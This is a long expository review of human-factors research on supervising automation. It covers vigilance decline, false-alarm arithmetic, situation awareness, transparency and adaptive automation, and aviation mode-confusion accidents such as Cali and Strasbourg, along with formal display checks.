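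Boredom is another possible explanation. If it were the only cause, giving people more to watch should hold their attention, but the evidence conflicts. In experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Another experimenter gave people three displays instead of one, and their performance deteriorated from the first signal.

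Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured mind-wandering directly in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays with a target, a statistical model that included only mind-wandering predicted their accuracy better than any model that also included how rare the targets were.

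Dewis and colleagues stop short of claiming that rarity has no effect of its own, though this would imply it if taken literally. Their timing data give a good reason for caution. Rare targets made people quicker to decide that a display was empty, whereas mind-wandering made them slower. Mind-wandering can explain why someone looks straight at a target without registering it, but not why people cut their searches short.

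A shift of effort explains that better. People appear to start a watch expecting more signals than they will get. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, until their reports roughly match the number of real signals. Klein and Feltmate note that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account. The account also fits the finding that people who practise with frequent signals keep detecting more of them when they become rare. If effort is involved, motivation should matter too, and the finding in the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* is consistent with that.

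Each explanation seems to hold under some conditions. The drained-resources explanation fits fast tasks that depend on memory, but few supervisors of autonomous machines do such tasks. They are more likely to watch a slow display on which almost nothing goes wrong, where reduced effort and mind-wandering are the greater dangers.

### Is unbroken attention possible?

Two papers from the University of Chichester argue that lack of effort does not fully explain lapses in vigilance. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. They point to evidence that attention pulses several times a second, that the brain networks behind it fluctuate, and that lapses increase with time on task even in people who have slept normally. Elite soldiers and experienced meditators can stay attentive longer than most people, but Sharpe and Tyndall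 believe they are managing the limit rather than escaping it.

That conclusion is probably right, but a dip in attention lasting a fraction of a second matters little if a warning stays on the screen for a minute. A designer needs to know how many faults people miss, and how soon, and can't learn this from an argument about perfection.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, suggest that there may be a biological limit on how long people can watch effectively, which neither training nor motivation can raise. They cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. They also say that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance in many of those studies. Their statistic, partial eta squared, leaves out variation due to other factors, so it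 can't support a claim that broad. They acknowledge that a hard limit remains unproven.

Critics have long doubted that laboratory results carry over to real jobs. Sharpe and colleagues cite Robert Mackie, who questioned in 1987 whether the research was ready to support countermeasures, and Randall Mumaw and colleagues, who studied nuclear plant operators in 2000. Experienced operators can use their knowledge of the plant and its procedures to decide what to check and when, which a person watching Mackworth's pointer could not do. Laboratory results therefore probably exaggerate how steeply performance falls in a job with some variety and meaning. They may also overstate the overall share of faults people catch, because Mackworth's participants had 36 signals an hour to find, while the supervisor of a reliable machine might not see a serious fault in months.

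### What an alarm changes

With a loud automatic alarm, nobody has to keep watching for a signal. But when faults are rare enough, most of the alerts from even an accurate alarm are false.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks. The alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds by mistake on 1% of normal checks. A million checks will include 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound for 1% of the 999,900 normal checks, producing 9,999 false alarms. In general:

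share of alarms that are right = (fault rate × detection rate) ÷ (fault rate × detection rate + normal rate × false alarm rate)

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99, or about 1%, signal real faults. Better detection would barely raise that share, because the alarm already finds nearly every fault. To be right half the time, the alarm would have to sound by mistake on only about one normal check in 10,000.

The alarm still cuts the supervisor's work from a million checks to about 10,000, and makes faults 100 times as common among the cases left to check. But only about 1% of the alarms are real faults, and at that frequency Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of their targets. A supervisor who missed the same share would catch about 69 of the original 100 faults. They would miss fewer if they could settle each alarm with a decisive test, such as sending a second camera to look at the valve. They could miss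 more if they had silenced 100 false alarms since the last real one and had come to expect another false one.

One of the 100 faults sets off no alarm. Only someone still watching would notice it, or notice the alarm failure that Bainbridge warned of, but having an alarm gives people a reason to stop watching.

### Remedies

Breaks are the remedy with the best evidence. In Mackworth's test, half an hour of rest undid the effect of half an hour of watching, so two people taking turns could in theory cover a long watch at close to their starting performance. Much shorter pauses can also help. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, detection and reaction time worsened much less when the task was interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes.

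Rotating staff between posts should work for the same reason if the next post is a real change. Moving someone from one quiet screen to another is less likely to help, because a new display may break the monotony without providing rest. Sharpe and colleagues call for trials of structured rotation in realistic simulations, and they point out that the field has no agreed limit, based on vigilance research, on how long a person should monitor continuously.

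A machine can also hand some of the work back to its supervisor. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored automation better after it had temporarily returned control to them, according to *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019). When other researchers switched control every 15 to 60 seconds, people performed better on the shorter cycles but had to work harder.

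Designers can also make the signal easier to notice. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals better when they are stronger, stay visible for up to about four seconds, or can be both seen and heard. This may be the easiest remedy when the machine can detect its own fault, but it doesn't help when the machine can't.

Where real targets are rare, an organisation can add artificial ones. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It then tells the screener that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it. This makes threats seem more common and gives the screener feedback. Mackworth found that feedback could reduce or eliminate the decrement. The method also lets managers estimate each screener's catch rate, which they can't do from real threats because there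 are too few.

Tests of the principle have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the detection of rare targets, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked, which was to break up long stretches of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts of common targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had made them more willing to report a target. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting artificial test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case.

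An airport may need many artificial targets. If one bag in 10,000 contained a real threat, it would have to insert 99 artificial ones for every 10,000 bags to bring the total to 1%, where Wolfe's searchers still missed 30% of targets. Reaching 10%, where they missed 16%, would take 999. Staff would also have to search another bag by hand for every false alarm the artificial targets provoked.

The artificial targets also have to resemble the real ones. Players of the screening game adjusted to how often each item appeared, and missed the rarest items even though illegal items as a whole were much more common. Wolfe also tried adding common targets to help people find more of the rare ones, but this did not work. An airport that inserts guns and knives may therefore keep its screeners good at finding those weapons but do little to help them find other kinds of threats.

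## Losing track of the situation while automation is in charge

A supervisor who notices that something is wrong must also work out what it means and where it will lead, which is hard after hours of watching a machine do the work. Researchers call this wider grasp of events situation awareness. The most widely used definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

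In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley analyses a crash in which the crew's awareness failed at every level. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, after leaving Miami an hour and a half late. The crew accepted controllers' offer of a different runway and then wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart marked Rozo with an R, so they entered R into the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route. In the computer's database, R stood for a beacon called Romeo, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali.

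For more than a minute the pilots did not perceive the turn. When they noticed it, they did not understand it and spent several minutes trying to find out what had happened. They then turned back towards Cali without projecting where their continuing descent would take them, and the aircraft hit a mountain. They knew their altitude, but Endsley found no indication that they knew how close the terrain was.

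The computer's display clearly showed the pilots their programmed route, which is what a crew needs to follow a plan. To change the plan quickly, they also needed to see where they were relative to landmarks and high ground, but the display did not show terrain height. Endsley recommended a single display combining the route with the terrain.

### Measuring what a supervisor knows

Asking people how well they understood a situation is unreliable because they may not know what they missed. Endsley's alternative is to freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays, ask participants what was happening, and check their answers against the simulator's records.

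Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, used this method with 30 university students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for those that reached the centre, and there were always more boxes than they could eliminate. In the trials that measured awareness, the researchers froze the task three times and asked questions at all three levels. For a task like this, the questions might be where a box was (perception), which box mattered most (comprehension) and which would reach the centre first (projection).

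The method tests what people can remember with the screens blank, which isn't quite the same as what they know. An experienced operator may not bother to memorise a pressure that is always visible on the same gauge, and would then fail a question that a glance at the gauge could have answered. The result also depends on which questions the researchers choose. If someone had frozen the Cali flight and asked the pilots for their altitude, they would probably have answered correctly. Participants who expect questions may also pay attention to things they would normally ignore. Nobody can freeze a real flight to check whether the results carry over.

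### How automation weakens awareness

A supervisor is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of a task because the machine is doing it. Endsley attributes this loss of awareness to three changes in the supervisor's work.

First, people check less often on something a machine is handling. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes what Endsley calls the "automation conundrum", in which operators pay less attention as a machine becomes more reliable and find it harder to step in. For cars, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but others did not fit that pattern. *The Out-of-the-Loop Concept* (2019), which records the conclusions of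 a working group from Europe, North America and Japan, cautioned that common claims about how increasing automation affects drivers lacked concrete evidence.

Automation also changes the feedback people receive. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that was losing power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected the resulting pull to one side, so the crew did not realise that anything was wrong. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. Automating an undersea robot could hide a problem in the same way. Someone turning a nut through a control that transmits force would feel the thread begin to bind, but a supervisor watching a progress bar would see only that the job was 40% complete.

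The last change is from acting to observing. A person who controls a process by hand has to predict what each action will do, and finds out at once if the prediction was wrong. A supervisor can watch the same events without predicting anything. Psychologists have similarly found that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

Experience with a machine is also less useful if the machine keeps changing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an AI agent that retains information between tasks may not behave as it did a week earlier, even if nobody has declared a change to the system. They argue that this adaptation, the agents' opacity and their delegation of work to one another erode the operator's mental model and leave less time to intervene. They infer this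 from how the agents work and did not test it on operators.

### The early experiments

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to find out how much of the problem came from moving from acting to observing. They gave participants a navigation task and an expert system to help with it, then made the system fail. The experiment compared five levels of automation, which MITRE's *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation* lists as none, decision support, consensual AI, monitored AI and full automation. The middle three roughly match levels 4 (suggestion), 5 (approval) and 6 (veto) on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

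People were less aware of the situation at higher levels of automation, and they took longer to make decisions after the system failed. The loss was mainly in comprehension, since people could still report what the displays had shown but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. The result suggests that showing a supervisor more data may not help much, because these participants had already taken in what was displayed.

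Kaber and Endsley's experiment with the coloured boxes compared ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the student, the computer or both monitored the boxes, generated strategies, selected one and carried it out. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped only to carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also helped to generate strategies. According to Endsley's lecture, students were slowest to recover from a failure when the computer had been working through a queue of tasks set up in advance.

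*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the fuller report of this experiment, complicates the earlier conclusion about awareness. Participants had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer made the selection. Handing over a decision may therefore free attention for the rest of the situation, at least when the person can still see everything on one screen.

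### The trade-off across 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues defend the general rule that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues had tested the rule in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation.

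For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and then from lowest to highest result, with ties where the results did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if the result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and around zero if there is no consistent trend.

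| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |

All four averages are in the direction the rule predicts, but individual experiments varied widely. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two. Endsley's own work produced results in both directions, with −0.84 from the navigation task and +0.60 from the coloured boxes. The method also doesn't account for the size of an effect, so a delay of half a second counts as much as a delay of half a minute if both are statistically significant.

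The pattern was more pronounced in six experiments where automation selected or carried out actions instead of only analysing information. The correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This makes sense if choosing an action forces people to understand the situation. A supervisor who receives an estimate of how corroded a nut is still has to think about whether to cut it, but one who receives the decision does not.

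The figure of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, helped write both studies. The distinction between analysis and decision is plausible and useful to a designer, but two experiments from one group can't show that it holds across industries.

Designers had hoped to avoid the trade-off with a moderate amount of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains their reasoning that people who stay partly involved might keep their awareness and skills while still benefiting from the machine. The combined results did not support a universally safe middle level. Each increase in automation tended to bring some benefit and some additional risk, so the right amount depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm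 a poor recovery would do.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the rule applies to complex work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they trace their disillusionment through studies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, whose simulator research on automation goes back to 1997. In their reply to Kaber, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. One of those four, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of automation on any of the measures. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the rule might describe simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

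Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested this prediction on licensed nuclear operators. In a full-scale plant simulator, crews used a computer system that guided them through procedures, with a manual version and three increasing degrees of automation. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. More automation did not reduce their workload or impair their handling of failures.

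Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the rule, because a valve in the plant failed while the automated system kept working. A system that guides a crew through a procedure might well help them deal with a stuck valve. To test the rule, the experimenters would have had to make the system skip a step or give bad advice. The experiment also did not measure performance in routine conditions, which is half of the predicted trade-off.

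They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They noted that only eight crews had worked in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference in how crews handled failures. Finally, they pointed out that the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

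*The Harder They Fall* (2020), by Jamieson and Skraaning, answered each criticism and maintained that there was little evidence for the rule in complex work. The small number of crews could explain why they found no effect on failures, but not why awareness went up. That increase depends on whether their measure of awareness was a good one. The objection about the valve is harder to answer, because a supervisor needs to cope with faults in both the plant and the automation, and the experiment covered only faults in the plant.

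In *Impact of Automation*, another study of complex work, Balfe and colleagues found that workload fell as automation increased, during disruptions as well as normal running, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This is good evidence that automation can help people through a disruption, but this study, too, does not show how they would manage if the automation caused the disruption.

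On balance, the evidence favours a narrower rule than Wickens and Onnasch proposed. Automation can leave people less able to cope when it fails, particularly if it had been making their decisions, but trained operators do not necessarily lose track of a plant because automation is helping them run it. Repeating the Halden experiment with deliberate errors in the guidance system would do more to settle the dispute than another experiment with students.

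### Explanation or label

Some researchers object to the concept of situation awareness. Endsley's lecture cites her review of major airline accidents between 1989 and 1992, which found that problems with situation awareness were a major cause of 88% of the accidents involving human error. But investigators usually infer the loss of awareness from the error. If the only evidence that the pilots lost awareness is that they flew into a mountain, saying they lost awareness doesn't explain why they flew into it.

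Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this argument in 2004. They compared the concept to folk psychology, in which a familiar label replaces an explanation of what went on in someone's mind. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, and that the two sometimes diverge. A pilot may understand a situation perfectly and still lack the skill to deal with it.

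Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma revived the criticism in 2024, citing work by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between measures of awareness and performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accuses the critics of "cherry picking", regards the 2008 reply as decisive and disputes Bakdash's analysis. If the relationship is weak, designers cannot assume that a display that improves answers in a frozen simulation will also prevent accidents. The concept could still be meaningful, since skill, luck and task difficulty also affect performance.

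Freezing a simulation to question the person before anything has gone wrong avoids the circularity, because the researchers score the answers without knowing how the person will perform later. The 2014 meta-analysis avoided it only in part. Alongside direct tests of awareness, it counted some errors, such as following the automation's bad advice, as signs of lost awareness. Part of its evidence that automation reduces awareness therefore shows only that people make more errors.

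The three levels of situation awareness are most useful to accident investigators as a list of questions. An airline can fix a specific problem, such as a crew knowing their altitude but having no display of the terrain, but it can't act on a finding that "the crew lost situation awareness."

### Displays that explain the machine

Designers could help supervisors keep track of a machine with a transparent display, which might show the machine's current goal, its reasons, its next action and how uncertain it is. Saghafian and colleagues cite a framework in which users should be able to find out why a system did one thing instead of another, when it is likely to fail and how to correct it. For the undersea robot, the display might show that it will cut the third nut in 20 seconds, but that it estimates only a 60% chance that the thread has seized. The supervisor would then have a reason to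 look at that nut more closely than at the others.

A presentation on a NASA training site raises the question of whether transparency could be a "free lunch", preserving the benefits of automation while improving people's response to its failures. The evidence is mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparent displays helped operators when the automation controlled individual plant components. They could not reproduce the benefit in a third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures. A display can easily show that a controller has closed a valve, but it is harder to show why a program has chosen a long sequence of steps, and the operator may not have time to read the explanation.

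The person's task probably matters too. In six of the studies in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, participants had to respond to the machine's proposals, for example by choosing which of several unmanned vehicles should search an area, so they had a reason to study the machine's reasoning. Someone monitoring a machine that acts by itself can ignore its explanations for hours without consequence. An explanation can also persuade people that a wrong answer is right, as happened when Shi and colleagues showed raters an AI model's reasons along with its suggested answers.

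*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) found that transparency in an automated assistant could even reduce pilots' awareness. In the experiment, 24 US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, did four jobs at once: keeping a moving circle on a target, responding to warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel. The assistant could take over some of the work. It displayed its state and reasons in half of the sessions and revealed much less in the other half.

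The transparent display increased the pilots' workload, and they understood and anticipated events better without it. Vogl and colleagues had expected the opposite. The display gave people who were already busy one more thing to read, so the result applies best to a crowded cockpit and may not hold for a supervisor with one quiet screen and plenty of time. The simulation was also simpler than a real aircraft, so there was less to explain. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight.

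### Automation that hands work back

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change. It can take on tasks when a person is overloaded and return them when the person has too little to do. In theory, returning tasks counters the shift from acting to observing more directly than a display can, because people have to act again. In Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, people monitored automation better after a period of manual control, which supports this idea.

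The difficulty is deciding when to make the change. A timer is simple but may return a task at a bad moment. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that responds to the controllers' measured vigilance. While they are alert, the automation resolves conflicts between aircraft by itself. When their vigilance drops, it leaves more of the work to them, highlighting aircraft that could come into conflict within 60 seconds and asking them to act. It also uses an eye-tracker to highlight any aircraft they have not looked at for too long.

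This arrangement gives people more responsibility just when their attention is at its lowest. That is reasonable if they have a minute to act and the system points to the problem, but dangerous if they need longer to rebuild their awareness. It is also difficult to measure a person's state reliably. Vogl and colleagues describe signals such as heart rate and pupil size as noisy and variable between people. Their experiment avoided the problem by using a computer model that estimated workload from the tasks on the screen.

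They also compared two ways of starting the automation. In the voluntary version, the assistant suggested taking over a task and the pilot decided, while in the forced version it took over without asking. Pilots understood the situation much better with voluntary handoffs, and the type of handoff affected awareness more than the display did (an eta squared, a measure of effect size, of 0.58 against 0.29). With voluntary handoffs, pilots also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking tasks it was already handling. Awareness was best with a voluntary handoff and the less detailed display.

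Agreeing to a handoff makes the pilot think about the task just before the transfer, which may be why it helped. But a pilot who is incapacitated or absorbed in another problem may not respond to the suggestion, and then a forced handoff may be safer.

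## Automation surprises and confusion about modes

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor was counting on. Often the machine is following its rules, but the supervisor is mistaken about what the rules are or which of them currently apply. For example, a supervisor can know exactly where an aircraft is and still be wrong about what its automation will do next.

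Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, recount a case from a Boeing 737 crew. The pilots had programmed the flight management computer to cruise at 31,000 feet, but controllers told them to level off at 29,000, and they did so without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they started down, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The rapid descent triggered an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

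### How a surprise arises

Most surprises involve a mode, a setting that determines how an automated system interprets inputs and behaves. An autopilot might hold a rate of climb in one mode and an airspeed in another. It can change modes without a command, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to fly too slowly. The display marks the change with a few letters. A pilot whose mental model, or understanding of how the system works, predicts that the old mode is still active may not notice the mistake until the aircraft flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. By then they might have little time to recover.

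A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. Psychologists first studied these errors in simple devices such as word processors, where a person could make them only by acting. With an autopilot that changes modes by itself, a pilot can also err by doing nothing.

Sarter and Woods use the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore to show how a mode can become active indirectly. In "open descent" mode, the engines idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by descending, regardless of any altitude limits in its programmed route. A pilot could select the mode by pulling the altitude knob, but entering a lower altitude would also activate it if the aircraft was already levelling off at the previous target. The pilot entered a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of that target, presumably without realising that being so close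 changed the effect of the entry. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

### What airline pilots did not know about their autopilots

In the late 1980s Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots about their automation, and more than half of those with over a year on the aircraft agreed that it still surprised them. To learn what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes and features they did not understand. With so few replies, pilots who had surprises to report were probably overrepresented, so their accounts are more useful than the percentages.

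Thirty-eight reports concerned the way the computer calculated and flew a descent, which many pilots could not picture. Another 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. If a pilot asked for too steep a climb, for instance, the autopilot would switch to a mode that protected airspeed, and the rate of climb could change dramatically. In 54 reports, the computer rejected pilots' entries, often because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software.

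Sarter and Woods then built these problems into a 60-minute simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about what the automation would do.

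| Question or task | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| Predict both main mode indications during the takeoff roll | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving the approach mode close to landing | 3 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in one common type of descent | 9 |

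The aborted takeoff shows why such gaps matter. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection when they described the procedure, and one of the four who included it did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. The pilots did not have to carry out the procedure, and some said later that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that they would have anticipated the need.

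The pilots also had trouble noticing when information disappeared. When the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway, the related symbols vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to realise. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can go for years without finding such a gap in their knowledge, because they can manage nearly every flight with a few familiar modes.

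Sarter and Woods later collected reports of surprises from pilots of the more advanced A320 and ran a full simulation of it. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to face more situations where they might intervene late, or not at all, when the aircraft began doing something undesirable on its own.

### How often surprises happen

Automation surprises are common in ordinary flying but rarely do harm. De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated that each experienced about three a year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, and up to 300 of them would put an aircraft into an undesired state. The totals would be lower if both pilots in a cockpit reported the same event.

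The cause of these surprises is harder to establish. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the same survey to compare two explanations, that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it, or that complex systems are hard to make sense of. Only 38 of the 180 pilots who described a surprise (about 21%) mentioned too much trust as a cause. About 89% said they had discovered the surprise themselves, and 59% trusted the automation just as much afterwards. They concluded that complexity was the better explanation.

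De Boer and Dekker's conclusion may be right, but their survey is weak evidence for it. Few people would describe themselves as complacent, and pilots cannot report a surprise they never noticed. In 63% of cases, pilots gave a system malfunction as the cause, making it the most common answer. De Boer and Dekker counted this as a misunderstanding of the system, reasoning that aircraft systems seldom fail. That is plausible, but they did not check it against maintenance records.

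Incident reports give a less favourable picture of how pilots discover surprises. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analysed 234 surprises that US airline crews had reported to a confidential safety database in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers were first to spot 63% of the deviations from course. Because pilots choose which events to report, the database can't show how common surprises are, but it does show what tends to come before them. In two-thirds of the 213 cases with an identifiable trigger, the trigger was a pilot's error in operating the automation. About half of those errors happened while the pilot was trying to follow an air traffic control instruction. More than half of all the surprises occurred during arrival and approach, when controllers change their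 instructions most and pilots have the least time to reprogram a computer.

### Strasbourg and the number 33

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended far too steeply, at about 3,300 feet per minute, and flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators could not establish with certainty why it descended so steeply, but they considered confusion between two modes by the pilots one of the most likely explanations.

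The A320's pilots could set a descent either as a vertical speed or as an angle, using the same knob and the same small window. In vertical speed mode, −33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. In flight path angle mode, the window showed −3.3, meaning 3.3 degrees. An aircraft flying at 145 knots covers about 14,700 feet a minute, so the two descents compare as follows:

3.3 degrees: 14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute

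3,300 feet per minute: about 12.7 degrees

The wrong mode made the descent almost four times as steep as intended, and the crew had about 47 seconds to notice. In that time, an aircraft descending at 3,300 feet per minute loses nearly 2,600 feet, compared with less than 700 on the intended path. The captain was probably flying by a head-up display that did not show the mode, and the aircraft had no system to warn the crew that they were nearing the ground.

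The relevant part of the autopilot is a small state machine, a list of states and the events that move the system between them.

| Active mode | Pilot's action | Next mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Turns the knob to 33 | Vertical speed | Descent at 3,300 feet per minute |
| Flight path angle | Turns the knob to 33 | Flight path angle | Descent at 3.3 degrees, about 850 feet per minute |
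| Vertical speed | Presses the mode button | Flight path angle | The knob now sets an angle |
| Flight path angle | Presses the mode button | Vertical speed | The knob now sets a vertical speed |

A pilot who thinks the autopilot is in flight path angle mode when it is in vertical speed mode will enter the intended number and get the wrong descent. This had already happened near Gatwick in July 1988, when an A320 crew intended a three-degree descent but left the autopilot in vertical speed mode and almost landed three miles short of the runway. After the 1992 crash near Strasbourg, Airbus changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute (−3300) no longer resembled one of 3.3 degrees (−3.3).

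### Checking a display by computer

Since a state machine is a mathematical object, a computer can check whether a display gives its users enough information to predict what will happen. Let D(s) stand for everything the pilot can see when the system is in state s, including how the aircraft is moving. Let N(s, a) be the state that follows event a, which may be a pilot's action or an automatic change. A simple version of the test considers any two states, s and t, that look the same:

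if D(s) = D(t), then D(N(s, a)) = D(N(t, a)) for every event a

If two states look alike on the display, the same event must lead to results that also look alike. Otherwise even a pilot who studied the display perfectly could not predict the next state. The A320's design would fail this test if its window showed only the digits 33, with no decimal point or mode label. Two aircraft in level flight, one in each mode, would look the same, but turning the knob would send one down almost four times as fast as the other.

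The real panel would pass the test because it had a decimal point and a small mode label. The test only checks that the information is there, so a panel can pass even if a busy pilot at night wouldn't read it.

Other checks compare the machine with what its users believe about it. Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann published a method in 2002 that uses one state machine for the automation, another for the user's mental model as training and manuals describe it, and a list of the differences that matter for the task. A program runs the two state machines together and looks for mismatches. The user may be wrong about which state the machine is in, not know about a change it can make, or expect a change it will not make.

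John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied a similar method to a surprise from a NASA simulator study by Everett Palmer. An MD-88 was climbing to 5,000 feet with its autopilot set to level off there. The autopilot switched to its "altitude capture" mode and began to level off. An instant later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode and cancelled the capture. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. Rushby wrote down a simple mental model in which the autopilot, once set to level off, stays set until it has done so. He then used a model checker, a program that works through every combination of states that the mental model and a model of the autopilot can reach. It found the sequence of events that had surprised the captain.

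Many pilots seem to have this gap in their knowledge. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain five surprises in which the automation had worked properly. In one, the pilot entered a new, lower altitude when the aircraft was already capturing the original one, and the aircraft kept climbing. Of the 89 pilots asked about this case, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave no acceptable explanation.

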